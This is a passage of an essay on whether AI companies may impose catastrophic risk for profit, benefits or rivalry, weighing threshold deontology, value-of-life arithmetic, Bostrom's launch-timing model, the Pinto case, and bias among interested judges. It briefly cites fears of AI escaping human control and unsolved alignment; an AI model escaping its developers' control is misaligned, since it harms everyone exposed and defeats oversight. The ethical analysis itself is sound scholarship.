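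The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster explained why the duty to shareholders can't override such constraints. In *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility*, he proposed a "principle of moral projection", under which we may expect the same kind of moral responsibility from a corporation as from a person. In a later article, *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), he agreed that managers owe shareholders something they don't owe anyone else, but argued that investors can't expect managers to do for them what it would be wrong for the investors to do themselves. He based this on an old legal maxim that nobody can give what he doesn't have. If I may not risk burning down a neighborhood to make my shares more valuable, I can't give a manager permission to do it for me, no matter how many other shareholders join me.

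One objection is that managers aren't simply the shareholders' agents, and that the law gives them duties to shareholders because this is good for society. If that is right, the firm's case is weaker, since a duty that exists for the public's benefit is a poor reason for endangering the public. A more serious limitation is that Goodpaster's argument doesn't show where the threshold is. If enough lives were at stake, the investors might be permitted to endanger people themselves, and then they could ask managers to do it for them. The argument does establish that a manager's duty to shareholders can't add to the case for release, so the stakes have to be high enough without it.

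### What a whole company is worth in lives

If all of these limits are mistaken and every dollar counts, how much risk could the entire value of an AI company, say $1.75 trillion, justify?

American regulators put a dollar value on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. A round $10 million is lower, which favors the company. At that price, the lives of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion. The whole company is then worth as much as a risk of extinction of

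$1.75 trillion / $80,000 trillion ≈ 1 in 46,000.

This is the highest risk that a consequentialist who counted only deaths and money could accept to save the company from becoming worthless. At a *k* of 50, the limit is about one in 2.3 million. Even at a *k* of 1, everything the world produces in a year, worth more than $110 trillion, would justify a risk of only about one in 700.

We can also run the calculation backwards. If a company accepted a given risk of killing everyone to protect $1.75 trillion, it would in effect be putting this price on each life:

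| Risk of killing everyone | Implied price per life |
|---|---|
| 1 in 46,000 | $10 million |
| 0.1% | about $219,000 |
| 2% | about $11,000 |
| 10% | about $2,200 |

Economists derive the regulators' figure largely from the extra pay that workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want $1,000 to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. It doesn't follow that any of them would agree to die for $10 million, so the figure isn't really the price of a life. People demand far more per unit of risk as the danger grows, so the true limit for a large risk is probably stricter. The figure also reflects workers' decisions about their own safety, and regulators use it to decide how much to spend on protecting people. Neither fact implies that a company may endanger people without their consent if it makes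 enough money.

Some corrections would help the company. People in poor countries can't afford to pay as much for safety, and with a worldwide average of $1 million per life, the limit would be one in 4,600. But then a poor person's right to life would be weaker than a rich person's, which no deontologist should accept. Other corrections would count against the company, because delaying one release would hardly wipe out its entire value, and its shares would be worth nothing anyway if everyone died.

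Putting a price on lives is much too lenient for smaller disasters. At $10 million per life, $1.75 trillion is worth 175,000 lives. Even someone with a *k* of 50 would have to let the company kill 3,500 people to keep its shares from becoming worthless. Hardly anyone who accepts a constraint against killing could believe that, which is a good reason to leave the company's value out of the calculation entirely.

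### The Ford Pinto

Ford is the standard example of a company that put a price on its customers' lives. The fuel tank of the Pinto, its small car of the 1970s, was prone to leak and catch fire in rear-end collisions. In 1977, the magazine *Mother Jones* published an internal Ford memo that compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks in crashes.

| | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
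| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137 million** |

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the usual story about the Pinto is wrong. In that story, Ford calculated that letting customers burn would be cheaper than spending $11 on each car. The memo behind it covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and it dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, to argue against a proposed federal regulation. The $200,000 it assigned to each death came from the regulator, the National Highway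 Traffic Safety Administration. *Mother Jones* had blamed the Pinto's design for at least 500 deaths, while the agency counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions.

Schwartz didn't clear Ford completely. The company had turned down inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's fuel system, partly to save money. In the best-known lawsuit, brought for a badly burned boy, a California appeals court noted that spending $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million.

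The memo resembles Scanlon's transmitter room, with 12.5 million losses of $11 on one side and 180 deaths on the other. Any driver should give up $11 to save a stranger from burning to death, but each $11 had only about a one-in-70,000 chance of preventing a death, and it would often have protected the person who paid it. A driver who knew the odds might reasonably have kept the money. That defense doesn't apply to the Pinto itself, because neither Ford's customers nor their passengers knew how vulnerable the tank was.

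The memo's conclusion also depended on valuing a life at $200,000. The change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000, which is roughly $5 million in today's money and well below what regulators use now. A company that accepts a 10 percent chance of killing everyone to protect $1.75 trillion values each life at about one-ninetieth of Ford's figure, even before adjusting that figure for inflation.

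## Could a mission justify the danger?

AI companies are more likely to defend dangerous work by arguing that it will do enormous good, or that somebody worse will do it if they don't, than by pointing to their share price. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes both arguments in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He warns that AI could escape human control or help terrorists kill millions, but he thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good, and that there is "a hugely better world on the other side of it". He also thinks that stopping is untenable because other developers would carry on.

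AI's benefits and the danger from rivals are separate mission-based arguments for building the system. Large enough benefits favor building it even if the firm has no rivals. A firm whose rivals are dangerous enough might also have reason to build it even if AI does nobody any good. But a firm can't make up for a weak argument about benefits by pointing to its rivals unless its own work would make them less dangerous.

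### Forty years or 1,400

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts numbers on the argument from benefits by asking whether launching an AI system far more capable than any human would lengthen the lives of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left. A superintelligent system might cure diseases and reverse aging. If this kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years.

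Let *p* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom rejects the popular comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because forgoing superintelligence would not keep people safe the way refusing to play roulette does. They would still die of other causes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill her, but without it she has only months to live.

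Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 percent risk. When a critic read the model that way, he answered that it is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The paper also says that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. The analysis leaves out future generations, a restriction Bostrom has said he wouldn't endorse all things considered. Counting every future person would lower the limit on risk to about one in a million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, if future people count, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

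### Should added years count?

The model gives no extra weight to deaths that the developer causes. A threshold deontologist would add some. As an illustration, suppose that each year of life lost in a failed launch counts as much as 50 years gained in a successful one. Failure costs each person 40 years and success adds 1,360, so the launch passes if

(1 − *p*) × 1,360 ≥ 50 × *p* × 40.

The highest permissible risk is then about 40 percent, which is surprisingly lenient. In the earlier calculation, which counted deaths, the permissible risk of killing everyone with a *k* of 50 was never more than about 2 percent, even if success would save everyone. The limit is higher here because 1,360 added years count as much as 34 lives of 40 years each, whereas the earlier calculation counted each person saved only once.

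The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live and how much they value the later years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that later years are worth less to them. He models this with a typical estimate from health economics. In the simple model above, that estimate makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times.

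| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if losses and gains count equally | Limit if losses count 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 1% |
| 80 years | 50% | 2% |
| 1,400 years, later years worth less | 93% | 20% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 40% |

It's unclear whether a threshold view may count added years like this. One reason to count them is that every rescue only postpones a death, and most of us think it matters whether the person rescued has 70 years ahead or a week. But suppose that in Foot's hospital, where making a gas releases fumes that kill a patient in another room, the gas would give two healthy people 1,360 extra years each. They would gain 2,720 years for the patient's 40 lost, a ratio of 68 to 1, so at a *k* of 50 the hospital may make the gas. Yet it may not make the gas to save 49 dying people who would each live another 40 years, because that ratio is only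 49 to 1. Hardly anyone who accepts a constraint against killing would agree with both verdicts.

A defender of the model could answer that, unlike the patient in the hospital case, everyone a launch endangers also stands to gain from it. But some of them might refuse the gamble, and they need protection from people who would take it for the chance of a very long life. A threshold deontologist could therefore count each person's gain as at most one life saved, which brings the limit back to 2 percent.

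Wealth is a weaker reason to accept the danger than longer life. The economist Charles Jones modeled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner runs the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. In an earlier paper, Jones argued that it can even be best to restrain growth, or to redirect research towards saving lives, because rich people have more to lose by dying than to gain by becoming richer. Jones's planner is a utilitarian, so a threshold deontologist would tolerate less risk.

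### Now or later?

Waiting can also make a launch safer, just as a heart patient can wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. By his formula, the best choice is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent, because after that another year of waiting loses more life than it saves.

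If we again count each year lost in a failed launch as 50, the best wait is about 26 years, and the risk at launch is 13 percent. Nearly half of the people alive today would die during that wait, but the firm wouldn't have killed them, which matters to a threshold deontologist.

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they can build an advanced AI system, then be ready to pause before putting it into general use, because researchers will learn most about its dangers once they can study a working system. In his models, the best pause at that stage usually lasts months or a few years.

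### The patients nobody asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that "Bostrom says not a word about consent". A heart surgeon needs the patient's permission, and to take such a risk with AI, Häggström asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

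That claim about public opinion is a guess, not a survey result. A supporter of an early launch could also reply that people misjudge their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and it would be an extreme case. Doctors sometimes override a confused patient's wishes to protect her, but they don't impose a large risk of death on a healthy patient on the grounds that she fails to appreciate how long she might live.

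Bostrom does discuss how people's interests differ. Old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives priority to those who are worse off, that favors moving faster. This is the best moral reason for haste, and well-off critics of AI shouldn't dismiss it. But it also means that a launch is a single decision for eight billion people with different interests, and working out what would be good for each of them is no substitute for asking them.

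Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The critic also pointed out that the simple model would then approve of killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that going out and killing a random part of the population may be different from letting technological progress continue, even if the results are equally good. Deontologists draw this kind of distinction, and it is a fair defense of a government that declines to ban AI. It is a weaker defense of the company that launches the system, because the company does more than let progress continue.

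### If rivals would build it anyway

Amodei calls stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries did, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to convince those countries to stop when AI is so valuable and nobody can enforce an agreement.

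Even if rivals will build a dangerous system whatever a firm does, that doesn't yet justify the firm in building one too, because it may only add to the danger. The firm has to show that its presence makes the rivals less dangerous, perhaps because they copy its safety methods or because it persuades governments to regulate them.

Suppose the rivals have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if the firm stays out, and 19 percent if it joins. Leaving other benefits aside, if *k* is 1, the firm's own systems may add at most one percentage point of risk, which keeps the total at or below 20 percent. If *k* is 50, they may add at most 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

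A bigger gap between the firm and its rivals helps less than one might expect. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, criticized Anthropic's lobbying. In the discussion, one participant imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15 percent if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do almost any mental work a person can) and at 30 percent if another company does. Such an employee might think Anthropic should hurry.

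The reply was that Anthropic's lower risk helps only if it builds AGI first and the others then don't build it. If they build it anyway, humanity has to survive both systems. Assuming the dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or about 40 percent, which is worse than the 30 percent if Anthropic had stayed out. Even if Anthropic's success removed the whole danger from its rivals, it would remove only two percentage points of risk for each point it added. At a *k* of 50, Anthropic would have to be fifty times as safe as a rival, with a risk of no more than 0.6 percent.

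That may seem too strict when the firm would certainly take the place of a more dangerous rival. If it replaced a 30 percent risk with a 15 percent risk, it would halve everyone's chance of dying, and it is hard to see what anyone could complain about. This is a good reason for a lower *k* in such cases, perhaps close to 1.

A firm can seldom be certain that its work will reduce the overall risk. It creates its own risk directly, while any reduction in its rivals' risk depends on how they respond. They might copy its safety methods, or they might see its latest model and rush to catch up. Nobody can measure the difference between a 20 percent and a 19 percent chance of extinction, and if the true figures are 20 and 21, the firm has increased the danger both directly and through its rivals' response. A threshold deontologist who accepts a low *k* for replacing a rival can still demand that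 the evidence for the reduction be about as strong as the evidence for the danger.

### Building a doomsday machine because others are

The same discussion on Samin's page led to a long argument between Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Neel Nanda, who researches AI safety at Google DeepMind. Pace thinks AI companies are building a doomsday machine, and that this is wrong even for a company that expects to be more careful than its competitors. Nanda claimed only that such a plan can be permissible if it makes extinction less likely overall. He wasn't defending everything Anthropic does.

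Pace compares the companies to someone who is offered a bargain by an assassin. The assassin is about to kill two people but will spare one if that person kills the other. Pace says anyone who accepts should still face prosecution for murder. He thinks people need rules like the one against murder because they can't foresee all the consequences of breaking them.

Nanda replied that if you refrain from murdering someone, that person usually lives, but if one company refrains from building AGI, another may build it and kill everyone anyway. Pace answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you are not allowed to try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

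Pace is clearly right about Bob, but the case may not tell us much about AI companies. The attempt on Bob is so wrong partly because you would be trying to kill him, whereas the companies hope that nobody dies. Nanda preferred the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. Pace objected that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. Both describe someone who already faces death, and they disagree about whether another person may expose her to a new danger to save her without asking.

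They also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Nanda thinks it is terrible to have them, since they could cause a nuclear winter, but he doesn't want countries to disarm while others stay armed. Pace said that if nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's existence, it might be right to disarm alone, and at the very least a country should campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

Some deontologists have condemned nuclear deterrence altogether. As McMahan (1985) explains in *Deterrence and Deontology*, they argue that it would be wrong to use the weapons, that it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do, and that a credible deterrent requires a conditional intention to use the weapons. McMahan opposes deterrence but rejects this argument. He thinks our main concern should be for the people who would die if the policy failed, not for the moral purity of the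 leaders who run it. That concern for potential victims applies fully to an AI company, although the argument from intentions wouldn't, because the company has no plan to kill anyone under any conditions.

The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Once two countries both have nuclear weapons, neither wants to use them, as a participant in the discussion on Samin's page pointed out. But AI companies have a commercial reason to keep using and improving their systems, and a second company doesn't stop the first from losing control of its system unless the second can build something that would protect people from that system.

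Pace allowed an exception for a company that loudly told the public to shut its industry down and lobbied hard for that to happen. He thought it might be appropriate, or at least no worse than "morally murky", for such a company to build dangerous AI. Nanda concluded that the two agreed in principle and were "just arguing over price". Another participant disagreed, arguing that such a company is closer to asking for the public's consent than to giving a good enough reason for endangering it.

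Nanda has a point, since Pace accepts that every rule has exceptional cases and so isn't an absolutist. But the size of *k* matters, because a person with a *k* of 1 and a person with a *k* of 50 will disagree about almost every plan an AI company could realistically propose. And Pace's exception depends on what the company has done to make the danger unnecessary, not on how many people the company would save.

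### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer worked out conditions of this sort for war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a government may deliberately kill innocent civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat. Walzer thought Britain might have met these conditions when it fought Nazi Germany alone and could strike back only by bombing German cities. He thought the justification lapsed once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and there were other ways to win. Most of the civilians killed by the bombing died after that point.

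A Nazi victory would have been as horrible in 1944 as in 1940, but by 1944 it was less likely, and the British no longer needed to bomb cities to prevent it. So high stakes aren't enough to justify such an act. It must also be necessary, meaning nothing less harmful would do, and a last resort, meaning the government has tried the alternatives or has good reason to think they would fail. Just-war theorists commonly add that it must be likely to succeed.

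The argument from benefits depends on whether the danger is necessary. Suppose the firm from earlier could let only drug researchers use its system, under close supervision. This would save 18,000 people instead of 20,000 and cause 100 expected deaths instead of 1,000. The restricted release would save 180 people per expected death, well above a *k* of 50. The full release would save 2,000 more people but cause 900 more expected deaths, a ratio of only about 2 to 1. The new drugs may therefore justify the restricted release but not the full one.

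The alternative to building superintelligence is to make medical progress without it. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for aging would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He doubts that such treatments will arrive soon, but a company that says it is racing to save lives should put a lot of effort into developing them.

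Disease is also a different kind of emergency from an invasion. A country that waits too long to resist an invader may lose the chance for good. Disease is imminent for the people who will die this year, but if humanity waits a year to launch the system, it will still be able to launch it, whereas a failed launch would remove every later choice.

The argument from rivals fits Walzer's conditions better, at least if a reckless competitor is about to launch. An authoritarian victory might also be a disaster of the kind he had in mind. Amodei worries that democratic countries could fall behind and be subjugated. That is hard to weigh against the risk of killing everyone. McMahan asks how sacrificing some people's lives compares with preserving the liberty and independence of others, and we can't use *k* to make that comparison because it measures only deaths. Many people would risk their own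 lives for their country's freedom, but it doesn't follow that a company may risk the lives of everyone, including the people who already live under the dictatorship.

The last-resort condition is even harder to meet, given Amodei's own proposals. He wants to deny authoritarian governments the chips and manufacturing equipment they need, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. Democratic countries could then use that time to build AI more carefully, and a common legal framework could manage the race among their own companies. If this would work, companies in democratic countries have an alternative to going as fast as they can. He reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures, although Anthropic has lobbied hard for them.

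The AI researcher David Krueger is more optimistic about stopping the race. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the heads of AI companies want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can. He said they are mistaken, and argued that nobody could continue at anything like the current pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them.

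A leading firm can also slow down without anyone's permission. Bostrom describes a front-runner that uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. He considers this one of the safer kinds of pause because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though he notes that current leads are only a few months long. Until a firm has used up its lead, it can't claim that its rivals leave it no choice.

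The last-resort requirement doesn't oblige anyone to try hopeless or dangerous alternatives. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could push the work into secret military programs or into the least cooperative countries, or let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A world government strong enough to enforce a ban might become a tyranny. These are serious risks, but they count against particular kinds of pause and don't excuse a company from looking for a better one.

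Whether a mission could justify the danger also depends on how likely it is to succeed. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company isn't clearly on track to solve it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A company may reasonably hope to find a plan as it goes along, but if it justifies a danger by promising to build superintelligence more safely than others would, it needs good evidence that it can.

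### A race the firm helped to start

The founders of several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, worried about what would happen if somebody else built AGI first. Each new company then became another rival for the others to worry about. One participant in the discussion on Samin's page argued that the leading companies determine how fast the field moves. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, its competitors put substantial resources into the same method. The participant guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI would arrive five to ten years later. That guess contradicts Amodei's claim that others would build it nearly as fast, and neither is easy to test.

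Suppose the rivals' risk was 18 percent before the firm existed, the firm's early releases set off a race that raised it to 20 percent, and its safety work now lowers it to 19 percent. The firm can truthfully say that its rivals would be more dangerous if it left today. But compared with never having started, it has added a percentage point to their risk, plus whatever risk its own systems carry. If we judge the whole plan, as we did with the police who lured the man in the wheelchair towards the bomb, the firm should never have started.

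That doesn't settle what the firm should do now. Someone who carelessly starts a fire may still break down a neighbor's door to rescue the people inside, and it would be absurd to let them burn because their rescuer started the fire. If staying in the race is the least dangerous option left, the firm's past doesn't make it wrong to stay. But Pace's warning still applies. He compared people who treat AGI as inevitable to a general who says war is coming anyway and so never takes responsibility for starting one.

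The firm's past affects how much it has to give up. A bystander might be excused from ruining himself to put out a fire, but the person who started it has much less excuse. So a firm that helped to create the race should accept large losses to slow it down, by giving up its lead and supporting rules that would bind it too. It could also promise in public to stop if its main rivals verifiably do the same. If the rivals are as determined as the firm believes, they won't stop, and the promise won't require the firm to stop either. If they accept, the firm no longer needs to build the system to keep them from building it first.

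## Can the people who stand to gain judge whether the threshold has been crossed?

An absolutist who is tempted to break a rule only has to ask what kind of act it would be. A threshold deontologist, who may break the rule if enough seems to be at stake, also has to estimate how much good the act would do and how much harm it risks, and compare the two against a ratio that nobody can fix exactly. People can therefore excuse themselves by being a little too hopeful at each step. Suppose the firm's release would really save ten thousand people and cause two thousand expected deaths, a ratio of 5 to 1. If the firm doubles the first number and halves the second, it gets 20 to 1.

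Absolutists can deceive themselves too, for instance by calling an intended death a side effect. Consequentialists are more vulnerable to errors in the estimates than anyone with a high *k*. If a release would kill as many people as it saves, the smallest error in its favor is enough for a consequentialist to approve it. Someone with a *k* of 50 would approve it only if errors inflated the ratio of people saved to people killed fiftyfold.

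### Plaintiffs and defendants

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied how people judge disputes in which they have a stake. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the design of their best-known experiment, run with two colleagues and published in 1995. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They guessed how much a judge had awarded the motorcyclist, earning a bonus if they came within $5,000, and then had half an hour to settle. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, with each $10,000 representing one real dollar. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

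Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. The researchers had expected this, because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in their review of this research, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

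Warning people about the bias didn't help. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Having people list the weaknesses in their own side's case helped much more. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to make such lists before negotiating. Without the lists, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than defendants did, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. With them, the gap was about $5,000 and 4 percent failed to settle.

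These effects may be smaller than they look. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, which seems too generous.

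Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found clear evidence of the bias in a larger study, in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading in class. Spamann randomly assigned each student to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a justice, and afterwards asked who would win. More than half of the students arguing for the government predicted that the government would win, but fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the defendant did. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. In two of the semesters, half of the students also read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but this made no detectable difference to their predictions.

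The students had nothing to gain from a win for their side, so the role alone shifted their predictions. A manager who has spent ten years building an AI system, and whose fortune depends on it, is much more attached to one side than they were.

### Do experts do better?

The evidence Korobkin collects in *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success* gives little reason to think that experienced professionals learn to correct for their interests. In one survey, 87 percent of magistrate judges placed themselves in the half of their peers whom higher courts overturn least often. In others, 94 percent of college professors thought they were above average at their jobs, financial analysts overestimated corporate earnings, and venture capitalists were too confident in picking which businesses would succeed. People also tend to be more overconfident when they believe they control the outcome,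 which should worry anyone who relies on a developer's confidence that it can control its own system.

Practicing lawyers predict better results for their own clients than the cases deserve. But Spamann points out that lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so they may have taken the case because they already believed in it. Similarly, people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to work at AI companies, so the staff would tend to be optimistic even if working there changed nobody's mind.

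The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about one in 100, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles, including *Challenger*, in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The managers could consult the same engineers, so ignorance is a poor explanation for an estimate that was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

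The history of the AI industry fits this pattern. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. One of these groups may be right about its rivals, but they can't all be the most trustworthy.

### Distrusting one's own conclusion

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, suggests that evolution may have shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for the good of the group. If so, we run on "corrupted hardware", and our sense that seizing power is righteous is little evidence that it would do any good. His remedy is a rule that sounds paradoxical: for the sake of the group, nobody should cheat their way to power, even if the group would benefit. He deliberately wrote "would benefit" rather than "would seem to benefit"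 because people would reply that in their own case the benefit is real.

A board's conclusion that the threshold has been crossed can be weak evidence that it has. Suppose that out of every 1,000 proposals to endanger the public for a greater good, ten meet the threshold. A board approves all ten, but also a tenth of the other 990. It then approves 109 proposals, of which only ten, or about 9 percent, meet the threshold. A board that knew this should doubt any conclusion that the threshold has been crossed, however convincing the argument seemed. Even if it approved only 1 percent of the bad proposals, about half of its approvals would be mistakes.

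An absolutist, by contrast, holds that murdering one person to save five is wrong even if you know it will work. Yudkowsky thinks that people can't know this as securely as philosophers' examples suppose. But he calls it a dodge to refuse to answer the examples on that ground, since the world can force such choices on us and every legal system accepts that some innocent people will be jailed. He regards the prohibition as consequentialist reasoning one level up, because people who let the ends justify the means tend to bring about terrible ends. Minds with the opposite bias would overestimate how much their own actions hurt others. They would need the opposite rule, or they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

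The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the experiments give a more direct reason to distrust the judgment of people who stand to gain. A threshold deontologist can also accept the argument, holding that a large enough emergency would justify breaking the rule but that people who stand to gain can't reliably recognize one. In practice, such a person would behave much like an absolutist, except that a less biased judge may be able to grant an exception.

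Yudkowsky thought that a well-designed AI could be trusted to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, because a tendency to be corrupted by power wouldn't appear in it spontaneously. His argument gives little support to a firm that wants to ask its own AI system whether that system should be released, because today's models learn from human writing and the firm decides which of their answers to reward.

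### Five developers and one mistake

Even unbiased developers would be dangerous if any one of them could act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everybody knows. The most optimistic scientist has decided for the whole group, and is likely to be the one who has made the biggest mistake.

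Suppose five developers could each release a similar system, and the release isn't justified. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If self-interest raises each developer's chance of error to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of five developers judging independently is wrong rises to 67 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, each developer would have to be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

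If the five decide by majority vote, and each has a 10 percent error rate, the chance that they wrongly approve the release falls to about 0.9 percent. Bostrom and his coauthors therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote, even if they are confident that the others are wrong.

A developer can also learn from the others' choices without a vote. Suppose a release is equally likely to be justified or not, and each of five developers independently judges this correctly 90 percent of the time. If one favors release and the other four have decided against it, the odds are 729 to 1 that the lone developer is mistaken. This inference works only if the others had a comparable system and chose to hold it back. If they haven't built one yet, their inaction is not evidence of danger.

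All of these figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. If the developers rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote won't correct the error. Competition also links their errors, because one release gives the rest a reason to hurry. Conforming to the majority is then bad advice, since the majority might be wrong for the same commercial reason.

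The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of five regulators can veto a justified release, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41 percent. Whether the danger is recklessness or excessive caution, a majority makes fewer mistakes than a rule that lets one person decide for everyone, so giving more people a veto is not the solution.

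### Who decides now

Companies mostly make these judgments themselves. In principles published in 2018, Google promised to proceed with risky applications "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues describe this as a very vague risk threshold. This is a threshold view, and the words "we believe" make Google the judge of whether it has met the threshold.

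Later safety frameworks are more detailed. Häggström describes OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which rated each model from low to critical in four dangerous areas, including cybersecurity and helping to make weapons. The highest rating counted as the model's overall risk, and OpenAI's own rules then determined what the company could do with the model. Under the revised framework of April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and itself judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

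Judgments by people who stand to gain aren't always wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator who often criticizes AI companies, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

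But people inside the companies seriously disagree. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The employees' doubts deserve extra weight because anyone who owns shares in the company has a financial reason not to have them. Their doubts also resemble those of the shuttle engineers, who were far more worried than their managers.

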